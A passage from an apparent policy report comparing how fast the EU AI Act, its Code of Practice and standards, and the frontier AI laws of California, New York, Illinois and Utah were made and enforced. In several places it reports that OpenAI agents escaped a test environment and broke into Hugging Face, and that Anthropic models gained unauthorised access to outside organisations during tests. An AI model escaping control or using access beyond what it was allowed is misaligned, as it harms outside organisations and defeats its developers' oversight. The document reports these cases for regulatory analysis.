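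Corporate Europe Observatory called the outcome a major victory for the largest AI companies. By its count, only GPT-4 was above the threshold at the time, so the two start-ups escaped the heavier duties. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the Act "perfectly manageable for us". But the three governments lost their main demand, since the duties stayed in the law and carried fines. Their idea of a code survived. The Act obliges developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves most of the detail to a later document. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had said in November that delegating the matter was "not the desired scenario".

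### Nine months for a Code of Practice

The later document was the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, opened the drafting on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and national governments. It had appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups:

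- Transparency and copyright, under the computer scientist Nuria Oliver and the law professor Alexander Peukert.
- Assessing systemic risks, under the AI researcher Matthias Samwald.
- Technical measures against those risks, under Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report.
- Risk management inside companies, under Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

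The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and participants commented on all three. The final text followed on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months after the opening meeting. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May, so the Code was ten weeks late, but it was ready before the duties began.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Under it, they are expected to write down how they will identify dangers, what level of risk they consider acceptable, and what they will do if a model exceeds that level. The dangers include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. These dangers are much closer to the concerns of 2025 than anything in the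 Commission's original bill.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties it explains bind every developer. A signatory can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission may consider that commitment when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign must satisfy the regulator some other way, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta didn't sign.

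Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta had complained about the second draft in a confidential lobby paper, calling it "regulatory overreach". Other critics said developers had too much influence. The AI Office gave developers separate workshops with the chairs, arguing that they would have to follow the resulting Code. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl had concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early on. Some privileged access was hard to avoid, because only the developers know in detail how they train and test their models. But Parliament did not vote on the Code, so its members could not weigh that access against the interests of others.

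### Late standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that bring together Europe's national standards institutes, to write technical standards for high-risk systems. The standards were to cover ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. A company that follows such a "harmonised standard" is presumed to comply with the law, a stronger legal benefit than the Code offers. The two organisations missed the deadline of the end of April 2025, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until the standards were ready.

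A joint committee called JTC 21 does this work, and its membership is confidential. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* identified 143 people who publicly claimed to take part, mostly on LinkedIn. Of these, 55% worked for corporations (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and only 13, or 9%, came from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee. People who advertise their committee work online may not be typical of its members, but the Commission did not dispute that industry has the majority. It replied that technical standards need industry's knowledge and that civil society is better represented here than in other areas of product safety.

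The number of people voicing a position matters in such a committee because it works by consensus. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous participant told the group about hearing similar opinions from seven countries and then realising that the speakers "all have the same line manager". Consultants do not have to say publicly whom they represent.

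A more basic objection is that the committee is deciding political questions. Standards bodies used to settle matters such as how flammable a toy may be, but JTC 21 has to decide how a company should look for bias in a recruitment system, and so in effect how much bias the law will tolerate. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, a conference paper, accepts delegation in principle, since elected governments also delegate to central banks. But it argues that experts need to be independent of those with a financial stake, reason soundly and inclusively, and be accountable to elected authorities. JTC 21, with its corporate majority and secret membership, does badly by this test. The Code's chairs were more independent, but they too answered to the Commission and not to voters.

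### The 2026 Omnibus

The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, in a package of amendments to EU digital law known as the Digital Omnibus. The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, reached a deal with Parliament on 7 May, and gave its final approval on 29 June. The process took a little over seven months, about a fifth as long as the original Act took.

A deadline helped the chambers agree. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and if the chambers had failed to agree, companies would have faced those duties without standards to follow. The chambers could prevent this just by changing some dates. Relieving companies of a duty is also easier than imposing one, because fewer people with money and lawyers object.

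The Omnibus delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council rejected some of the proposed relief. They restored a requirement that companies register a system even if they consider it exempt from the high-risk rules, and they shortened the extra time for marking AI-generated content from six months to three.

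They also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission had opened an investigation into the social network X in January 2026 over such images from its AI tool Grok. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Union went from a public scandal to a binding rule in about eleven months because, as with ChatGPT, it already had a suitable bill in progress.

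The Omnibus changed little for frontier models. The duties that took effect in August 2025 stayed in force, and the Commission's powers began on schedule. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay did not directly affect those powers. The package also clarified that the AI Office supervises systems built on a company's own model, such as ChatGPT, so OpenAI does not have to deal with 27 national regulators.

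### Enforcement from August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, examine their models, order them to reduce risks and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In the year before, developers already had duties under the Act, but the Commission could not penalise them for ignoring those duties. During that year the AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues" with the companies, which it still regards as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

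The AI Office took its first formal step within a month, when it sent two sets of requests for information. One set went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the informal dialogues. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the AI Office, dates the first requests to 24 August, but *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, published on Mondaq, gives 29 August. The Mondaq article describes the requests as legally binding, and a company that answers falsely or incompletely risks a fine. The requests therefore count as the first enforcement of the Act against frontier developers. They came 64 months after the Act was proposed and are about the mildest form of enforcement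 available.

Two sets of incidents soon led the AI Office to ask harder questions. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic had disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control and mentioned recalls as a last resort. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews.

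The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the agents were being tested when they escaped. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing but said that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission can also point to Article 55, under which developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The duty to address development risks would have little effect if everything before the sale were exempt. But a court could read it as covering only models that eventually reach the market. The Commission has asked whether the break-ins affected organisations in the EU, and its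 case would be weaker if they did not.

OpenAI and Anthropic had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission then planned to open formal proceedings against both companies within weeks, though it might wait until January 2027 (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The Commission's only official comment was that it was assessing the replies. By early December, it had not fined any frontier developer or ordered any model off the market.

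Staffing is one likely constraint. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, but hiring them depends on the 2027 budget. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the Office. American pressure may be another constraint. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore affect trade talks in which the AI Office has no part.

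### How slow was it?

The dates support those who see the Act as an example of democratic slowness. Between Parliament's vote on its position in June 2023 and the start of enforcement, the time horizon of the leading models grew from minutes to hours. Counting from April 2021 exaggerates the delay, since the rules for general-purpose models responded to a product that did not exist then. But even counting from the release of ChatGPT, it took 32 months for the first of those duties to apply and 44 for the Commission to gain its enforcement powers. The two chambers needed only about a year of that time to agree on the rules. A shorter gap between duties and powers would have saved more time than faster debate, and would have given the AI Office its powers before the OpenAI agents escaped.

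Delegation seems to be fast only if someone has the authority to settle disagreements and a deadline to meet. The Act's defenders have a good argument for delegation in the Code, which covers the part of the Act most exposed to technical change. It was finished within a year of the Act's entry into force and covered risks that the original bill had ignored. Its chairs could settle disagreements themselves, and they wrote for a few dozen developers. JTC 21 also works under delegated authority, but three years after the Commission's request companies still lacked the standards they needed. The committee needs consensus among national delegations and is writing for thousands of companies in many industries. The Commission had the power to issue its own specifications if the standards were late, but it asked for a postponement instead.

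The drafters also sacrificed public involvement for speed. In *Regulating AI without the people*, Alrawi (2025) complains that the consultations on the Act were largely inaccessible to ordinary citizens, and he wants member states to hold local forums before they implement it. Such forums might improve decisions about which risks to tolerate, but they would help less with the technical parts of the Code and would lengthen an already long process.

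A code can adapt only within the limits of its statute. Its drafters could add loss of control to the list of dangers, but they could not repeal the exemption for research, which lawmakers wrote when they expected the danger to begin once a company put a model on sale. Lawmakers could have revised the exemption in the Omnibus, but the Council held its final vote about two weeks before the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Unless the courts accept the Commission's reading, closing the gap will require another bill that both Parliament and the Council approve.

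## California: from the 2024 veto to the 2025 frontier law

California's legislature has passed two bills on frontier AI, both written by state senator Scott Wiener. Each passed within nine months of its introduction, far faster than the European Union enacted its AI Act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 did, so weakening the requirements may have been necessary to get a law so soon after the veto.

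### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered adapted versions of these models if the adaptation took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model commits with little human oversight.

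Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under its control. The shutdown duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

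Before releasing a model, developers would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The bill's strictest clause would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

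The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest covered model, those caps were $10 million and $30 million. A court could also award damages or order the developer to stop. A developer that caused harm was not automatically liable, because much depended on whether it had taken reasonable care. A court would consider how good its safety protocol was, whether it had followed the protocol, and how it compared with rivals.

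### Supporters, opponents and the veto

The final votes were 48 to 16 in the Assembly on 28 August 2024 and 30 to 9 in the Senate the next day, according to the Wikipedia article on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Wiener presented the bill as a way to write into law what large AI companies had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Its supporters included Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The state's main business lobby, CalChamber (2024), said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as the global centre of the industry.

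Frontier developers disagreed about the bill, although the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) attributes the opposition to Silicon Valley as a whole in its title. OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted the federal government to set such rules, and Google and Meta objected too. Anthropic asked for changes, and after Wiener accepted many of them, it told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill. Scientists were also divided. Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued that it would hurt university research and openly shared models.

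In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's thresholds. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to basic functions of large models. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing, and said any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". But he rejected two of the opponents' broader arguments, agreeing with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and accepting that a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did not act.

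The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. SB 1047 had passed the Senate with three votes more than that threshold, but the Assembly with six fewer. According to the California State Assembly (2024), members had 60 calendar days to consider a veto, not counting joint recesses. They let this one stand, as the legislature has done with every veto for more than 40 years.

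### The expert working group

In the same month, Newsom asked three people to advise the state on how to govern AI. They were Li, who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. They assembled a group of scholars, mostly from Stanford and Berkeley, who published a draft report on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June.

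In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing research and endorsed no particular bill. They argued that evidence of a danger need not come from past harm, since people can predict the effect of a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. Much of their evidence came from other industries. ExxonMobil's internal models predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Tobacco companies suppressed research on their products. The group did not accuse AI developers of doing the same, but it concluded that governments should draw on companies' expertise and have independent people check the companies' claims, which it called "trust but verify".

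The draft drew more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from universities, businesses and civil society. Some respondents objected that AI companies publish far more about risks than tobacco or oil companies did. Others said the science of testing models was too immature to support audits. Opinions on compute thresholds ranged from "necessary" to nearly useless. In response, the group strengthened its criticism of thresholds based only on training compute and put more emphasis on defining reportable incidents narrowly at first, so that serious reports would not be lost among minor ones.

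The final version also included evidence of risk that had appeared since March. In one test OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This was the kind of evidence Newsom had asked for, but it came nearly nine months after the veto, an awkward delay given the group's own warning about timing. The group noted that the federal government took almost a decade to require seat belts after Volvo introduced the modern type in 1959, and said that society had only a fraction of that time for AI.

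### SB 53 as enacted

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the training-cost test. It puts most duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they measure catastrophic risk, decide whether their precautions are sufficient, protect unreleased models from theft and manage the dangers of using models internally. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Each company writes its own rules, since the law does not set an acceptable level of risk or require any particular precaution. The attorney general can penalise a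 company for breaking its rules, but the company may change them as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

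Employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks can tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger, even if the company has broken no law. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

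Only large developers face the act's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no civil penalty if they don't.

The law follows the working group's advice closely in some places and hardly at all in others:

| Subject | Advice of the working group | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Disclose risks, precautions and security measures | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it |
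| Tests before release | Disclose results and how independent the outside testers were | Large developers must summarise results and the extent of outside involvement |
| Incidents | Require reports from developers, accept them from users, define incidents narrowly at first | Follows all of this advice |
| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting reports of dangers that break no law, and covering contractors | Protects such reports, but only from employees who work on risk |
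| Outside assessment | Treat it as essential, and protect independent researchers from bans and lawsuits | Requires no audit and does not protect researchers |
| Data and use | Disclose sources of training data and how people use the models | Has no such duty |
| Thresholds | Do not rely on compute alone, avoid generic tests of company size, provide for updates | Uses compute and company revenue, and leaves updates to the legislature |

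SB 53 adopted most of the group's advice on disclosure but little of its advice on verification. The group had cited the tobacco and oil companies to argue that disclosure alone was insufficient, because a company can mislead the public about evidence that is already available. A large developer must now say how it uses outside assessors, but it may apparently answer that it uses none. A separate bill, SB 813, proposed private verifiers recognised by the state.

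SB 53's thresholds also fit poorly with Newsom's veto message. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but SB 53 also covers only large models and puts its main duties only on large companies. Its text acknowledges that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law. His change of mind is defensible, because a crude threshold does less damage when it determines who must publish documents than when it determines who may release a model. But SB 53 is worse than SB 1047 at meeting his other demand, that the law keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 would have had a state agency update the compute thresholds every year by regulation, with the approval of a new nine-member board. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, so each one must go through both chambers and the governor again.

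### Did the report rescue the bill?

The four dates suggest at first that California recovered from the veto very quickly:

| Step | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 7 February 2024 | 7 January 2025 |
| Final vote in the legislature | 29 August 2024 (204 days) | 13 September 2025 (249 days) |
| Governor's decision | Veto, 29 September 2024 (235 days) | Signature, 29 September 2025 (265 days) |
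| First duty in force | None | 1 January 2026 (359 days) |

The main safety duties became law even faster than the table suggests. The version of SB 53 that the Senate passed by 37 to 0 in May 2025 mainly protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Wiener added the duties for frontier developers after the working group published its final report in June, and they became law 104 days after that report. The act cites the group among its reasons, and *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the act as adopting key elements of the report.

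However, the legislature had already passed SB 1047. The Senate's final vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), almost the same as for SB 1047. In the Assembly, support rose from 48 votes to 59, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Newsom, the only veto player who had rejected SB 1047, signed SB 53. The report may have persuaded him, or given him a respectable reason to sign. He may equally have signed because the bill was milder. We can't separate the two explanations, because he never had to decide on a strict bill that the experts supported or a mild bill without a report behind it.

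The veto also delayed regulation. Under California's usual rule for new laws, SB 1047 would have taken effect on 1 January 2025, a year before SB 53 did. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year. California enacted a frontier law 600 days after SB 1047 was introduced, and the law's first duties took effect after 694 days. That is much faster than the European Union, but still nearly two years.

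### What the weaker bill bought

The 2025 bill dropped the strongest duties in the 2024 bill, yet it took 45 days longer to move through the legislature. Both bills passed at the very end of the legislative session, after which the governor has about a month to sign or veto. This calendar, which has no equivalent in the European institutions, seems to explain the pace of both bills better than their contents do. The concessions probably persuaded Newsom to sign the 2025 bill.

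They also made the bill easier for companies to accept. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or an agreement with a federal safety agency. The final law grants a small part of this request: the Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal incident-reporting standard that is roughly as strict or stricter. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the final vote, lists no frontier developer as a supporter or opponent, but the opponents it lists include trade associations such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which Google and Meta belong. The bill's sponsors argued that its demands were minimal compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily.

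The rush at the end of the session did reduce scrutiny. The Assembly rewrote the bill on 5 September, about a week before the final votes, and the arguments printed in the Senate analysis were out of date. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, attacked a $100 million threshold that the bill no longer contained. The sponsors praised a power for the attorney general to update the bill's definitions, which had also been removed.

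SB 53 omits the vetoed 2024 bill's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, along with its shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and duties on computing clusters. The attorney general can seek a fine if a developer's required document is missing or false, or if the developer breaks its own safety commitments, but the act gives the office no power to ask a court to stop a release. The maximum fine is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue per violation for a company with $500 million in revenue, whereas the EU's maximum is at least 3%. SB 53 also displaces city and county rules on catastrophic AI risk adopted since the start of 2025, so a Californian city could not regulate that risk as Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated gene splicing.

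SB 53's narrower definition of an incident may matter most in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to report this within 72 hours if the failure of its controls had demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents are not known to have injured anyone. Without a death or injury, OpenAI would have to report the escape only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

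In return, California got a law that is in force and counts as a binding decision, at least for large developers. A company could previously ignore its own safety framework quietly, but now the framework is public and a court can hold the company to it. False statements about catastrophic risk also carry a penalty. The regular summaries on internal use are valuable too, because a company may use its most capable model for months before customers see it, and the European rules are least certain in that period.

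Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the law works. A lawsuit by the attorney general would be public, but incident reports, whistleblower complaints and internal risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, a year after the duties began, the Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries that combine the incidents and omit the companies' names. Enforcement may also be limited. The state's Department of Justice estimated that it needed eight staff and about $2 million a year for an earlier version of the bill, and said it could not do the work without new money.

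## New York, Illinois, Utah and Colorado

An American state can regulate companies that do business there, wherever they are based. New York's frontier law, for example, covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. One willing state can therefore bind developers across the country, and opponents who want no rules at all have to win in fifty capitals. But fifty legislatures can also write fifty different laws, and technology companies cite that danger when they ask Congress to stop the states. Four states that have tried to regulate AI since 2024 got very different results:

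| Step | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | Utah (HB 286) | Colorado (2024 law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 5 March 2025 | 24 January 2025, on another subject | 20 January 2026 | 10 April 2024 |
| Enactment | 19 December 2025 (289 days), final text 27 March 2026 (387 days) | 6 July 2026 (528 days) | None | 17 May 2024 (37 days) |
| First duty in force | 1 January 2027 (667 days) | 1 January 2027 (707 days) | None | 1 January 2027, under a replacement law (996 days) |

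Enforcement cannot start before January 2027 in any of them.

### How New York's governor rewrote the RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act came before the New York Assembly on 5 March 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY A06453*. Both chambers had passed it by 12 June, but the legislature did not deliver it to Governor Kathy Hochul until 9 December, according to Open States, which tracks state legislation. In New York, the governor's period for signing a bill starts only on delivery, and legislative leaders often hold back a contested bill while the governor's staff negotiate changes.

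Hochul signed it ten days later, on condition that legislators pass an agreed "chapter amendment" in the new year. She complained that the bill imposed broad duties concerning large models "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White.

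The amendment repealed the entire original text and replaced it. The version legislators passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), resembled SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. The final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, mostly follows SB 53, the weaker bill he signed.

| Subject | As passed in June 2025 | Final text of March 2026 |
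|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some smaller models trained on their output | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on training frontier models | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
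| Incidents to report | Theft of a model, failure of controls and similar events, if they show a higher risk of critical harm | Mainly events that cause death or injury |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | The attorney general may seek them | Not mentioned |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

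The 90 days ended on 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment, so the stricter version was nominally in force for a short time.

Timing helped the weaker text. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, California's SB 53 was still mainly a bill to protect whistleblowers. By December SB 53 was law, and Hochul could offer legislators a complete alternative that the large developers would soon have to obey anyway. Legislators who refused it risked a veto. California's law therefore made it easier for New York to reach an agreement, but that agreement followed California's terms.

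New York did improve on California's SB 53 in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce registration and can add reporting requirements by regulation, whereas California's legislature has to vote on every such change. Large developers pay for the office and must file an ownership statement before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. This requirement is weaker than a licence because the office cannot refuse the filing on safety grounds. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. The statute also sets the thresholds for who must comply, so the office can't lower them if smaller models become dangerous.

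### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois's SB 315 began in January 2025 as an amendment to an unrelated statute. In May 2026 the state Senate replaced its entire text with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act and passed it on 21 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The House passed it within about a week. Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026), a software company's blog post, gives the votes as 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July.

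The new requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an audit. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it has published in part, but may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and take no notes.

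The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. METR had to accept Anthropic's redactions as a condition of its voluntary review in 2026. The public version of an Illinois audit will also leave out some of what the auditor saw, but the developer will not be able to refuse the audit.

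The audit mostly tests whether a company has followed its own safety framework. The act, like California's, lets each developer decide what risk is acceptable, so a company with a lax framework could follow it perfectly and pass. The company also picks the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said at a panel in Washington in December 2026 that lawmakers first had to define what an AI audit would measure. His objection is fair, because Illinois refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for accounting but have not yet been agreed for frontier safety. The 18 months between signature and the first audits leave some time to write them.

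### What copying saved

Most of the Illinois act comes from other states. California's law supplied the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, the definition of catastrophic risk, the ten subjects a safety framework must cover, and the regular summaries of risks from internal use. The 72-hour deadline and the ownership statement match New York's. Neither enacted law contains the audit clause, although SB 1047 had a similar requirement. Part of the clause's wording seems to come from the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it. Both texts require a developer to keep an unredacted document for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, although Hochul's amendment had already removed that passage from New York's law.

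Copying saved time mainly before the formal process began. California took 600 days to get from SB 1047's introduction to a signed law, a period that included a veto and an expert report. Illinois had its own law 280 days after California's, without an expert inquiry like the one that took California about nine months. Nine months is a reasonable guess at the time saved, but the dates cannot prove it because nobody knows how long Illinois would have taken without a law to copy. The 528 days in the table overstate the time Illinois spent on its law, since SB 315 had nothing to do with frontier AI for most of that period.

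Illinois then lost the time it had saved, because its framework duty starts 544 days after the governor's signature, compared with 94 days in California. Developers already have to publish a framework under SB 53, so the public's main loss is 18 months of audits. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, it would grow about 23-fold over that period.

New York and Illinois both copied SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which may not cover the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, five days before that attack began. New York's original text would have required OpenAI to report a critical failure of its controls if the failure demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. New York's new office may be able to widen the reporting rules by regulation, but Illinois would probably need another legislative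 vote.

### Utah and the White House letter

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), or HB 286, had a better definition, which counted any loss of control that demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone was hurt. The bill, by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia, otherwise followed California closely. Its penalties matched New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fiefia added a duty to publish a child protection plan for chatbots that have at least a million monthly users and that minors are likely to use.

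Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year. A House committee approved HB 286 on 27 January 2026, a week after its introduction, by 8 to 0 with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). The full House never voted on it. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The memo gave no legal reason and proposed no changes.

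Accounts of what killed the bill differ. The legislative record in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* shows that the House "circled" the bill (postponed the vote on it) on 5 February. It went back to the House Rules Committee on 3 March and expired with the session on 6 March, without reaching the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) wrongly says that it died in the Senate after the letter. This may be a confusion with a different Fiefia bill, on companion chatbots, which the Senate rejected on 6 March. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) places the letter a few days before the postponement, but it came a week after.

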